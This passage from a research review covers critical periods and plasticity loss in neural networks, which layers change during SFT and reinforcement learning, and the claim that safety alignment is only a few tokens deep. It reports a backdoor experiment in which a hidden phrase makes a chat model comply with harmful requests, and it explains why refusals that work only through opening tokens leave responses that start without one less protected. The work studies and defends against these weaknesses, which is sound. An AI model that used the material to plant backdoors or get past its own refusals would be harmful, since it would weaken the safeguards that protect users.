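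Achille and colleagues had also seen a critical period with a constant learning rate, so learning-rate decay can't be the whole explanation. But their constant rate was 0.001, a fiftieth of the usual starting rate, and Pawlak found that recovery improved with higher rates after the reset. This matters for language models because post-training lowers the learning rate instead of raising it. Olmo 3's peak learning rate in SFT, for example, is between a sixth and about a quarter of its pretraining rate. If a model seems rigid at that stage, part of the reason may be the learning rate its developers chose.

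### Language models learning a second language

People find a second language harder to learn after childhood, and adults rarely lose their first one. Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, tested whether language models show either effect. They trained GPT-2 (137 million parameters) and RoBERTa (125 million) models from scratch on English and either German or Finnish, using 600 million tokens per language for six epochs. For some models, they alternated between the two languages from the start. For others, they finished training on the first language before introducing the second.

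Neither effect arose spontaneously. Models trained on English later generally ended up at least as good at it as models trained on it from the start. They also forgot almost all of their first language, even when they were trained on 48 passes over the first-language data before the switch instead of six.

Some of the late learners' advantage in English could come from no longer having to model both languages, since they spent the last half of training on English alone, at the expense of the first language. When Constantinescu and colleagues continued training on the first language during the second stage, GPT-2 did worse in English than it had with English alone, and RoBERTa did better. In neither case did the first stage prevent the model from learning the second language.

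Both human-like effects appeared once the researchers built in a loss of plasticity. They used elastic weight consolidation, which adds a penalty to the loss in the second stage:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{2}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathcal{R}(\theta)$$

$\mathcal{L}_2$ is the ordinary loss on the second language. The penalty $\mathcal{R}$ grows as weights move away from their values at the end of the first stage, and fastest for the weights with the most Fisher information about the first language. With this penalty, the models kept part of their first language but learned English much less well. When the penalty was strong enough to preserve the first language fully, the loss on the second was roughly 1.5 nats higher, a very large gap for a language model.

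*Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?* (2025) reports a similar result for HuBERT, a model that learns from raw speech. The model distinguished the sounds of its second language better when training on that language started later.

These results may be compatible with the blur experiments. Blur removes low-level detail, and the image networks recovered easily from changes that left that detail intact. But the results refute the claim that any successful learner will develop critical periods simply by learning.

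### Persistence without lost plasticity

Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, found lasting traces of early training in networks that remained fully able to learn. Children adopted into a new country often lose their first language entirely. To model this, the researchers trained speech recognizers on one language and then switched abruptly to another. They left out the usual learning rate decay, so a shrinking step size could not have preserved the traces.

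After Plantinga and colleagues switched the model's training from German to French, its accuracy on German fell to 25.9% within 4,000 updates. Its accuracy with shuffled audio was 25.4%, so by this measure it had lost its German. It ended up as good at French as a model trained only on French (93.6% against 93.7%). But when it was trained on German again, it reached 70% accuracy in 14% fewer steps than the French-only model. It also needed 13% fewer steps than a model that had switched from English to French, so a general benefit of having learned two languages can't explain the difference.

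Plantinga and colleagues call this a critical-period effect, but by the definitions above it is persistence, because early German did no lasting harm to the model's French. In three of the four language pairs they compared, the trace of early exposure peaked after roughly 5,000 to 6,700 updates on the first language and weakened slightly with more.

### When GPT-style models start to lose plasticity

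The most direct study of plasticity loss in language models is *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, June 2026). The researchers trained eight GPT-style transformers with 5 million to 314 million non-embedding parameters. The models cycled through eight languages, training on 5 billion tokens of each before moving to the next. At the end of each cycle, the researchers copied the model, trained the copy on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, recorded how quickly its loss fell, and discarded it. They reset the optimizer at the start of each language, so its stored averages could not explain slower learning.

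Most of the models at first got better at learning Vietnamese, because knowledge of other languages transfers. Then the trend reversed in all eight. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues define the onset of plasticity loss as this turning point, and they fit a power law to it:

$$T = 1.3\times10^{-5}\,P^{0.8269}$$

$P$ is the number of parameters outside the embedding table, and $T$ is the number of 5-billion-token blocks before the onset. The onset comes at about $6.5\times10^{4}\,P^{0.8269}$ tokens. Doubling $P$ multiplies this number by 1.77, so larger models train on more tokens before they decline, but fewer tokens per parameter.

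| Parameters | Observed onset (tokens) | Onset according to the power law |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 30 billion | 22 billion |
| 12 million | 30 billion | 47 billion |
| 27 million | 80 billion | 93 billion |
| 39 million | 90 billion | 124 billion |
| 53 million | 270 billion | 160 billion |
| 83 million | 270 billion | 230 billion |
| 106 million | 310 billion | 280 billion |
| 314 million | 590 billion | 690 billion |
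| 1 billion | not tested | 1.8 trillion |
| 7 billion | not tested | 9 trillion |

The fit is decent but loose. The exponent has a standard error of 0.10, which puts 1 within two standard errors of the estimate, so the data don't firmly rule out an onset that grows in proportion to model size. The last row extrapolates to a model 22 times larger than any tested. If that extrapolation holds, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, trained on about 6 trillion tokens, would not have reached its onset.

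The onset is also mild. It is the point where further training stops helping the model learn Vietnamese, well before the model becomes worse at learning it than it was at the first test. The 27-million-parameter model passed this point at 80 billion tokens and fell back to its first score only at about 320 billion. The changes in score are also small. At its best, the 314-million-parameter model improved on its first score by a little over 1.5%.

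Ordinary pretraining doesn't switch abruptly from one language to the next, so Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also trained three models on a fixed mixture of all eight languages. These models eventually declined too, though the largest took 475 billion tokens to fall back to its first score. The researchers conclude that standard language models will lose plasticity if pretraining goes on long enough. The three models had only 5, 12 and 27 million parameters, so this is a projection for large models. The result is still important because it shows that the decline doesn't require sudden changes in the data.

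*FIRE* (2026), which proposes a way to partly reinitialize networks, reports the same tendency in language models, which did worse in a second round of pretraining the longer the first had lasted. However, resetting all their weights did not produce better models. What a language model has already learned helps it learn new text, and in this test that benefit outweighed the lost plasticity.

### Overtrained models and weight decay

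Longer pretraining can also harm a model in a way that looks like lost plasticity but may be closer to the opposite. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned successive checkpoints of OLMo-1B to follow instructions. The checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion before fine-tuning, but worse afterwards. It scored up to 3% lower on an instruction-following test and about 2% lower on standard reasoning and knowledge questions, which put it level with a checkpoint pretrained on half as much text. They saw no such effect in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

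Springer and colleagues attribute this to growing fragility. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the weights of small models, those pretrained for longer lost more of their ability to predict ordinary text. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect.

They also derive the result for a simple two-layer linear network. Such a network learns the features of its data one at a time, in decreasing order of strength $\sigma_1 > \sigma_2 > \dots$. Learning feature $n$ lowers the loss by $\sigma_n^2$, but it also gives noise something new to damage. If $d$ is the width of the network and the noise has variance $\gamma^2$, the loss after adding noise changes by at least

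$$(2d\gamma^2-\sigma_n)\,\sigma_n$$

when the network learns that feature. The expression turns positive once $\sigma_n$ falls below $2d\gamma^2$. From then on, every weaker feature the network picks up makes it worse after the disturbance, even though it makes the undisturbed network better.

Overtrained models can be fragile and still easy to change. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) describes them as "shifted towards plasticity", meaning they learn new features and forget old ones more readily, and links this to the learning rate in pretraining. In standard theory, training tends to increase a network's sharpness, the curvature of the loss around its current weights, up to a ceiling of $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, so lowering the rate raises the ceiling. In two open models, SmolLM3-3B and Apertus 8B, estimated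 sharpness stayed flat while the rate was constant and climbed when the rate fell. SmolLM3 also began to forget more in fine-tuning when the rate started to fall.

Rofin and colleagues say that they can't technically claim causation, and an earlier result suggests that learning-rate decay isn't the only factor. In Springer and colleagues' small-scale experiments every run brought the learning rate down to zero, and fragility still grew with the number of tokens. (A longer run does spend more steps at low rates, so the two accounts could both be right.)

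Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues treat overtraining as a form of plasticity loss. They note that their power law predicts that plasticity loss begins at 1.8 trillion tokens for a 1-billion-parameter model, close to where overtraining began to harm OLMo-1B. The agreement is weak support for the law, because their study measures how fast a model learns a new language, while the OLMo-1B study mostly measures how much ability a model retains after fine-tuning.

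Developers can influence plasticity through weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. In AdamW, the weights $\theta'_t$ that result from the ordinary update become

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta'_t-\gamma_t\lambda\theta_t$$

where $\gamma_t$ is now the learning rate and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the decay, usually 0.1. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, pretrained Llama-2 and OLMo-2 models of up to 4 billion parameters with different values of $\lambda$, then fine-tuned them on 12 tasks. Values above 0.1 gave better results after fine-tuning in both model families.

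This held even where stronger decay made the base model worse. For an OLMo-2 model pretrained on 140 tokens per parameter, the loss after pretraining was 2.609 with $\lambda=0.1$, 2.621 with 0.3 and 2.706 with 1.0. But after fine-tuning on reasoning problems, the model with 0.1 was noticeably less accurate than the other two, and the model with 0.3 was the most accurate, so choosing the base model with the lowest loss would have given the worst result.

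Han and colleagues measure plasticity by how well a model performs after fine-tuning, so a model that starts with more useful representations counts as more plastic even if its weights are no freer to change. Their analysis suggests that this is part of what happens, since linear probes predicted the topic and sentiment of a text more accurately from the activations of models trained with stronger weight decay.

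One of the 12 tasks was safety training. The researchers mixed between 300 and 2,000 safety examples into 20,000 ordinary instructions and scored the harmfulness of the model's answers to 100 malicious requests. Stronger weight decay in pretraining improved the results on this task too. They didn't test whether it also made the safety behaviour easier to undo with further training. It might have, since they found that more plastic models sometimes kept less of their earlier knowledge.

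### Evidence about layers and values

The second-language experiments, the power law and the overtraining results all describe the network as a whole. Only a few of these studies examined individual layers, and they found effects at different depths.

Achille and colleagues calculated Fisher information for each layer of their image classifier. In a network that had always seen sharp images, the information was concentrated in the middle layers. After 100 epochs of blurred images, it was concentrated near the output, and the middle layers remained underdeveloped even after the images became sharp. When the blur ended sooner, some of the information moved back to the middle. The lowest layers hardly differed between the networks. The lasting damage was therefore mainly in the middle layers, which a strict bottom-up order would not predict.

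In Plantinga and colleagues' speech models, the traces of the lost language were almost entirely in the first four of 12 encoder layers. The researchers then swapped groups of layers between the model that had previously been trained on German and the one that had been trained only on French. The difference in relearning speed shrank most when they swapped the first four layers. This result is stronger evidence than a comparison of activations because the swap intervenes on the layers.

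Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues counted dormant units, MLP neurons whose average activity is at most 1% of the average in their layer. In two of their models, these accumulated in the next-to-last layer, where they made up more than 95% of the units in one model and nearly 80% in the other. This seems to conflict with the idea that late layers keep their plasticity longest. But dormant units aren't a reliable sign of plasticity loss, because their share did not keep rising in the 12-million-parameter model, even though its loss of plasticity was among the most severe.

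The speech result is the best support here for premise 4, that a network stores early data deeper in its structure. But it applies to low-level features of sound, and the higher layers kept almost nothing of the first language. The image networks likewise recovered from shuffled labels and upside-down pictures, which leave low-level detail intact. If values depend mostly on high-level concepts, as seems likely, these experiments suggest that later training could overwrite early values fairly easily. This conclusion extrapolates from speech and images, and values might behave differently if a language model relied on them for much of what it learned afterwards.

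None of these studies shows a critical period for values, and none was designed to look for one. Only Han and colleagues' safety task concerns alignment, and they varied weight decay, not the timing of the data. Experiments that move safety data to an earlier stage of training come closer, but a better result from early data would not be enough to show a critical period. Researchers would have to withhold or distort morally relevant text for a limited time, restore it, and find that the model never caught up with a control that had seen the same amount. They would also need to try raising the learning rate after restoring the text, because that alone repaired most of the damage in image networks.

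## How far each layer moves in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning gives a more direct test of premise 2, that the late layers change most readily once pretraining is over. In supervised fine-tuning, the late layers move furthest, but the changes most closely linked to better performance are in the middle layers. Reinforcement learning changes a similar share of the weights in almost every layer.

### A thousand supervised fine-tuning runs

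In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 12 base models of roughly 7 billion parameters: four mainly for English, four for Chinese and four for Japanese. Their ten datasets, all in English, cover general instructions, coding, mathematics and older language-processing tasks. Most runs used 1,000 examples and ten epochs. Some runs updated every weight, and others used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. Of the 1,070 runs, 1,059 finished. The researchers scored the models on 12 benchmarks and report results mainly for ten of the base models, because evaluation conditions for the other two were inconsistent.

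Weight change grew towards the output. Harada and colleagues then asked, for each layer, whether the runs that changed it more also gained more accuracy. If $d_{\ell,m}$ is the weight change of layer $\ell$ in fine-tuned model $m$, and $g_m$ is that model's gain in accuracy over its base model, the correlation is

$$c_\ell=\frac{\sum_m (d_{\ell,m}-\bar d_\ell)(g_m-\bar g)}{\sqrt{\sum_m (d_{\ell,m}-\bar d_\ell)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_m (g_m-\bar g)^2}}$$

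where the bars mark averages over the models. This was highest at about 0.6 of the way from input to output, or around layer 19 in a model with 32 layers.

The two results are compatible because the correlation does not depend on how much a layer changes on average. Suppose three runs improve accuracy by 1, 2 and 3 points. A middle layer moves by 2, 4 and 6 units in these runs, and the last layer by 10.0, 10.1 and 10.0. The last layer moves further in every run, but its movement has a correlation of 0 with the accuracy gains, while the middle layer's has a correlation of 1.

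A layer might change a lot in every run because of something the runs share. For instance, Harada and colleagues put all their training examples into the same question-and-answer template, and learning it may have required large changes near the output regardless of the dataset's content. Some of the change in fine-tuning also has little to do with the task. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) reports that the main direction in which activations shifted mostly affected features incidental to the skill in the training data. That direction accounted for 68% to 79% of the variance in the shift in an early layer and 17% to 33% in a deeper layer, depending on the task.

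Harada and colleagues also estimated the intrinsic dimension of the activations, which is the number of coordinates needed to describe a set of points. (Points on a crumpled sheet of paper lie in three-dimensional space, but their intrinsic dimension is 2.) They ran nearly 10,000 prompts through ten base models and 100 fine-tuned versions. Fine-tuning made little difference to the dimension in the lower half of the network, but the fine-tuned models had a clearly higher dimension from about 0.6 of the depth to the output. The increase in the late layers may simply carry over from the middle ones.

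The correlation doesn't show that changes in the middle layers caused the gains. The runs used different training data, which could have caused both the changes and the gains. Harada and colleagues found that models gained more from datasets they could already predict well, and such datasets might also change the middle layers in a particular way.

The gains are also in scores on benchmarks of mathematics, coding, knowledge, exam questions and instruction following, so they are not evidence about values. The closest to a test of values is TruthfulQA, which uses questions that invite common misconceptions, and the study groups it with the knowledge tests. None of the benchmarks tests whether a model refuses harmful requests or what it does when two values conflict. The correlation between weight change and success on tests of those behaviors could peak at a different depth.

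### Training only the middle layers

In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) went further and chose which layers to train. They first compared published checkpoints from before and after SFT for Mistral-7B and for OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They measured raw weight change only in the attention matrices, where it was again largest near the output.

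Activations also diverged most near the output. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the CKA similarity between the base and SFT versions stayed above 0.98 until layer 56 of 64, then fell to about 0.94 at the last layer. By this measure, the models diverge much later than the relative depth of 0.6 that Harada and colleagues reported, so the depth at which fine-tuning seems to take effect depends partly on the measure.

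Zhao and colleagues then applied LoRA only to the layers between 20% and 80% of the model's depth. OLMo 2 7B reached 37.5% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, compared with 28% when they applied LoRA to every layer. Mistral-7B and other sizes of OLMo 2 showed the same tendency. Training only the bottom 20% or only the top 20% of layers gave worse results.

If plasticity means readiness to change usefully, the middle layers were more plastic in this test, even though they move less than the late layers in ordinary fine-tuning. The middle block has three times as many layers as the top or bottom block, so comparing them is not quite fair, but its size can't explain why training it alone beat training the whole network. Zhao and colleagues attribute the advantage to the middle layers' ability to combine new information with what the model has already learned, whereas in the late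 layers new information overwrites existing features. The advantage might be smaller, or absent, for a task that mostly requires a new style of answer.

### Sparse updates in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning appears to leave most weights unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan et al., 2025) compared ten published models before and after this stage, counting DPO and similar methods as reinforcement learning. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights had the same value afterwards, to within 0.00001, while only 6% to 15% were unchanged after SFT. Even after more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, 86% of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's weights were unchanged.

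Mukherjee and colleagues looked at each layer of two models, one trained with DPO and one with PRIME, a method that also rewards intermediate steps. They found changed weights throughout the layers, with a similar share in nearly every matrix. The main exception was layer normalization, which hardly changed.

The updates also had nearly the highest possible rank. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it contains, and the updates' average rank was between 99.2% and 99.8% of the maximum. A sparse update can still have full rank. For example, changing only the diagonal of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix alters 0.02% of its entries, but the update has rank 4,096. LoRA typically does the opposite, altering every entry through a low-rank update. So although reinforcement learning changes few weights, its updates can affect almost any direction in a layer's input.

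To test whether the other weights mattered, Mukherjee and colleagues went back to the starting model and trained only the weights that had changed. The new model matched the fully trained one in 94.0% of its weights for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME, and the remaining weights differed by less than 0.0001. It did at least as well on every test.

The sparsity of these updates has been traced mainly to the training data. When a model learns from text close to what it would write itself, few weights need to change. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left 91.2% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar text left only about 7% unchanged. Removing a penalty for drifting from the starting model made almost no difference (68.8% unchanged without it, 69.8% with it). Preference training might therefore change nearly every weight if the replies it rewards are very unlike the model's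 own.

### Number formats and thresholds

The share of unchanged weights also depends on how a computer stores them. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, not the group behind the two Zhu, Li studies above) points out that these models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which the gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their size. The gap is about 0.008 near 1 and about 0.00006 near 0.01, so adding 0.001 changes a stored weight of 0.01 but not a weight of 1.

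A fixed tolerance can also miss changes to small weights. With a tolerance of 0.00001, a weight of 0.0001 could change by 5% and still count as unchanged. Zhu and colleagues used a tolerance proportional to the weight's size and found that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 19% after SFT. This contrast is weaker than the one in the earlier study. When they raised the learning rate, so that more of the tiny updates were large enough to change the stored weights, most of the sparsity disappeared.

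Other ways of counting changed weights give very different results. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports that about 98% of the weights changed in every fine-tuned version of Qwen3-14B it examined, including the one trained with reinforcement learning. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, counts a weight as changed only if it moved by more than 1% of the standard deviation of the weights in its matrix, and found no changed weights by that measure in either of two models.

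Relative weight change is more informative here. In *What Broke & Why*, reinforcement learning changed the weights by only about 0.11% in both the attention and MLP parts of a 14-billion-parameter model in which every weight could change. The change was even smaller, about 0.015%, in a 32-billion-parameter model trained with LoRA.

### Where reinforcement learning makes its changes

Zhu and colleagues found that separate reinforcement learning runs changed more of the same weights than would be expected by chance. The five runs began from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model but used different data and methods. For each matrix in the 13th layer, they compared pairs of runs, dividing the number of weights that changed in both runs by the number that changed in at least one. The result averaged 0.55 to 0.60, depending on the matrix, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 by chance.

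The runs tended to change weights other than what the researchers call principal weights, which are the largest entries in an approximation of each matrix that uses only its strongest directions. SFT, by contrast, noticeably rotated those directions.

Zhu and colleagues' explanation starts from the fact that each step of reinforcement learning changes the model's output only slightly. For a small change $\Delta$ in the weights, the shift in the output distribution, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is about $\tfrac12\Delta^\top F\Delta$, where $F$ is the matrix of Fisher information. Suppose a step can shift the output by at most $K$, and $F$ is at least $\mu$ in every direction the step uses. Then

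$$\tfrac12\,\mu\,\|\Delta\|^2 \le \tfrac12\,\Delta^\top F\,\Delta \le K, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \|\Delta\| \le \sqrt{2K/\mu}$$

The weights can move furthest in the directions that affect the output least, where $\mu$ is small. Zhu and colleagues argue that this steers updates away from the principal weights. They think each step is limited even without an explicit penalty for drift, which would fit Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that removing the penalty barely mattered.

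In a test of this idea, rotating the weights of two layers without changing the model's output reduced the overlap between runs to chance in those layers, while the overlap stayed high in the others. The arrangement of the pretrained weights therefore helps determine which ones change. Models trained to follow instructions with DPO and a related method showed the same avoidance of principal weights, so it isn't specific to mathematics or coding.

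*When Gradient Importance Lies* (2026) measured how strongly training pushed on each layer under group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning that scores several replies to a prompt against one another. The most active 30% of layers received 35.7% of the training signal, compared with 30% under an even split. For supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the paper cites an earlier finding that the top 30% of layers receive more than 80%.

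Even the least active layers were necessary. Reducing their LoRA rank from 32 to 20 lowered test accuracy but not the reward during training. These measurements of reinforcement learning and DPO give little support to Premise 3, that alignment training mostly changes the late layers. But even if the changed weights are spread evenly across layers, some layers may move farther than others.

### Changes in activations

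Even a small change in the weights can reorganize a layer's activations. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) used GRPO to teach small models to play tic-tac-toe. They then examined 11 of the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, using sparse autoencoders and two-dimensional projections of the activations.

The biggest reorganization was around layer 12, while early and late layers stayed comparatively stable. The researchers measured how well the main axis of the map separated groups of board positions using an F-statistic, which compares the variation between groups with the variation inside each group. At layer 12, the statistic fell from 5,285 to 316 for whose turn it was and rose from 274 to 2,330 for how far the game had progressed. Strategic situations, such as having to block an opponent, remained poorly separated.

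Linear probes on the original activations gave almost the same accuracy before and after training. Nagar and Tan conclude that GRPO made some information more prominent without adding new information. The F-statistics may be misleading because this kind of map can exaggerate or hide distances.

The layer that changed most was also not where the model settled on its move. Nagar and Tan took 100 pairs of similar boards with different best moves and copied activations at the answer position from one board to the other. At layer 25 this switched the model to the other board's best move in 66 cases, compared with 10 without copying. At layers 13, 17 and 21 it had no effect. (Copying at a single position is a limited test of the middle layers, because later attention can still bring in the real board from earlier in the prompt.)

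Comparisons like this usually involve one trained model, but two runs of the same training also differ from each other. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, measured that variation in Qwen3-1.7B. They recorded which sparse autoencoder features at layer 14 were active together with which features at layer 22, and kept the 10,000 strongest pairs. If $E$ and $E'$ are the sets of pairs from two versions of the model, the distance between them is

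$$D = 1-\frac{|E\cap E'|}{|E\cup E'|}$$

Training has a detectable signature if the trained models are further from the base model than they are from one another.

| Training | Distance between runs | Distance from the base model |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, 29 steps | 0.034–0.038 | 0.057–0.062 |
| DPO, 29 steps | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.036 |
| GRPO, 100–300 steps | 0.035–0.039 | 0.034–0.039 |

SFT had a clear signature, which Chen and colleagues also found in Llama-3.1-8B. DPO's signature was borderline, and they detected none for GRPO, although it improved the model's accuracy on its task. The number of trainable weights can't explain the difference, since SFT updated 0.37% of the parameters through LoRA and GRPO could update all of them. GRPO may still have changed the activations in a way that every run shared, or by less than the normal variation between runs. The study analyzed only two layers,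 so it can't rank layers by how much they change.

*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) also reports a difference between SFT and reinforcement learning, this time in individual features. SFT created many features specific to the new model and suppressed many old ones, while reinforcement learning made fewer and milder changes.

### Predicting the affected layers

Which layers fine-tuning affects may depend more on the model than on the new data. In *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five chat or instruction-tuned models on five datasets each. They then restored a few neighbouring layers at a time to their earlier weights and recorded how much the loss rose. A large rise means the changes in those layers mattered. The ranking of layers was similar across datasets, with average rank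 correlations from 0.61 to 0.87 depending on the model.

They could largely predict the ranking before any of this fine-tuning took place. For each layer $\ell$, they averaged its CKA similarity with the $k$ layers on either side:

$$\delta_\ell=\frac{1}{2k}\sum_{\substack{j=-k\\ j\neq0}}^{k}\mathrm{CKA}\big(X^{(\ell)},X^{(\ell+j)}\big)$$

A low $\delta_\ell$ means that the representation changes sharply from one layer to the next. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, $\delta_\ell$ was low between layers 8 and 14 of 32, and restoring the old weights did the most damage in those layers. The rank correlation between $\delta_\ell$ and the loss after restoring the weights was between −0.84 and −0.88 for this model, and between −0.51 and −0.97 for the other models.

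The prediction failed for the raw pretrained Llama-2-7B, the model that matters most to premise 2, with correlations between −0.31 and 0.15. So the method can help predict what further fine-tuning will do to a chat model, but there is no good evidence that it can predict which layers a pretrained model will use when it first learns to be an assistant.

Liu and colleagues also found that training only the five layers with the lowest $\delta_\ell$ in Llama-2-7B-Chat reduced the loss faster than training the five with the highest, and came close to training the whole model. They then fine-tuned models on data containing a backdoor, a hidden phrase that makes a model comply with harmful requests. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the attack succeeded on 35.0% of test requests when every layer could change, 17.7% when they froze the five layers with the highest $\delta_\ell$, and 9.0% when they froze the five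 with the lowest. Unlike the benchmark studies, this experiment measured harmful behaviour directly, and again the most important layers were not the last ones.

"Most changed" has several meanings in these studies, and only some of them refer to the weights:

| Study | Training method | Measure | Layers most changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harada and colleagues | SFT | Weight change | Late |
| Harada and colleagues | SFT | Correlation of weight change with benchmark gains | Middle, at about 0.6 of the depth |
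| Harada and colleagues | SFT | Intrinsic dimension of activations | From about 0.6 of the depth to the output |
| Zhao and colleagues | SFT | Weight change in attention; CKA with the base model | Late |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Reinforcement learning and DPO | Share of weights changed | Nearly even across layers |
| Zhu and colleagues | Reinforcement learning and DPO | Position of changed weights within each matrix | No ranking of layers; updates avoid principal weights |
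| *When Gradient Importance Lies* | GRPO | Strength of the training signal | Nearly even across layers |
| Nagar and Tan | GRPO | Organization of activations | Middle, around layer 12 of 28 |
| Chen and colleagues | SFT, DPO and GRPO | Pairs of features active together | No ranking of layers; clear signature only for SFT |
| Liu and colleagues | SFT of chat models | Rise in loss after restoring old weights | Where activations already shift sharply, around layers 8–14 of 32 in Llama-2-7B-Chat |

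## Four meanings of shallow alignment

Premise 3 claims both that alignment training mostly changes the late layers and that the change is superficial. Researchers often call alignment shallow, but the word has at least four meanings. Alignment might mainly affect the first few tokens of a response, depend on few parameters, sit in the late layers, or be easy to reverse with further training. Only the third meaning is about layers, and the best-known evidence for shallow alignment is about tokens.

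### Few output tokens

The token claim comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They compared Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with the aligned versions their developers released. The aligned models nearly always refused harmful requests with stock phrases. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

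To see how far into a response alignment has an effect, the researchers showed the base and aligned models the same harmful requests with the same harmful answers. At each position $t$ they measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions of the next token:

$$D_t=\sum_{v}\pi_{\mathrm{aligned}}(v\mid x,y_{<t})\,\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{aligned}}(v\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(v\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

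Here $x$ is the request, $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far, and $v$ runs over all possible tokens. $D_t$ is zero if the models agree completely. $D_t$ was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues found the same pattern in 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models, where the divergence fell from about 1.8 to about 0.5 within 20 tokens. Alignment therefore still changed the later predictions, but less than the early ones.

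A few tokens can make such a difference because a pretrained model can already continue a refusal once it has been started. The base Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When Qi and colleagues started its response with a refusal phrase, this fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. A model can therefore do well on safety tests if alignment training just makes such openings likely, but it then has much less protection when a response begins without a refusal.

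How many tokens alignment affects depends partly on the training method. The token claim would be false of a model whose $D_t$ stayed high throughout the response, and some methods come closer to this than others. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on examples in which a response starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal, which greatly increased the divergence at later tokens. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar effect from a staged version of DPO. Its measure of how strongly training suppressed unsafe text averaged 9.0 for the staged version and 3.3 for standard DPO between tokens 20 and 100. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model assesses the conversation before deciding how to respond, and the divergence peaks around the decision instead of at the first token.

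Alignment may also be shallow in that it fails to prevent harm in later tokens, even when the model has a strong internal representation of that harm. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn at different points in a response and examined the activations there. The further the response had gone, the more easily a linear classifier could tell harmful content from harmless content.

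### Why training favours the opening

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai et al., 2026) explains the pattern for SFT and DPO. The explanation starts from language models' tendency to continue a response in the direction it has already taken. The paper formalizes this tendency by assuming that after some position $t_c$, the base model gives each next token of the training response a probability above $1-\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is small.

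SFT shows most simply why this matters. The loss for one token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct token. A training step pushes that token's score up in proportion to $1-p$. If the base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.05, the push is 0.95. If it gives a later word a probability of 0.99, the push is 0.01, or 95 times weaker. (A long response has many later words, so these small pushes can still add up.)

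The general argument uses the chain rule. Let $z$ be the scores that the model converts into probabilities, and let $C$ be an upper limit on how strongly the weights $\theta$ affect them. Then for every position after $t_c$,

$$\|\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta\|_F \;\le\; \left\|\frac{\partial p_\theta}{\partial z}\right\|_F \|\nabla_\theta z\|_F \;<\; C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$$

The first factor is small because a model that is nearly certain of the next token barely changes its prediction when the scores shift a little. Later tokens therefore contribute little to the update. An update driven by the opening tokens also has little effect on later predictions, even though the model uses the same weights at every position. DPO's gradient is also a sum over tokens, so it behaves similarly, assuming the base model confidently continues both the chosen refusal and the rejected harmful reply. After one step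 the later predictions have hardly changed, so the next step has little effect on them either.

The proof applies only to limited amounts of training, since the permitted learning rate shrinks as the number of steps grows. Its main assumption is also much stronger than the data support. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening, but Lyu and colleagues argue that values around 0.5 are high for open-ended text. With $\epsilon=0.5$, the bound is $C$, which holds for any prediction. The argument gives good reason to expect later tokens to change less, but not to stay the same.

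Reinforcement learning needs a different derivation because the model learns from its own responses. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, defines $h_t$ as the expected harmfulness of the finished response, given its first $t$ tokens, and shows that

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Harm}(y)]=\sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[\mathrm{Cov}\big(h_t,\;\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

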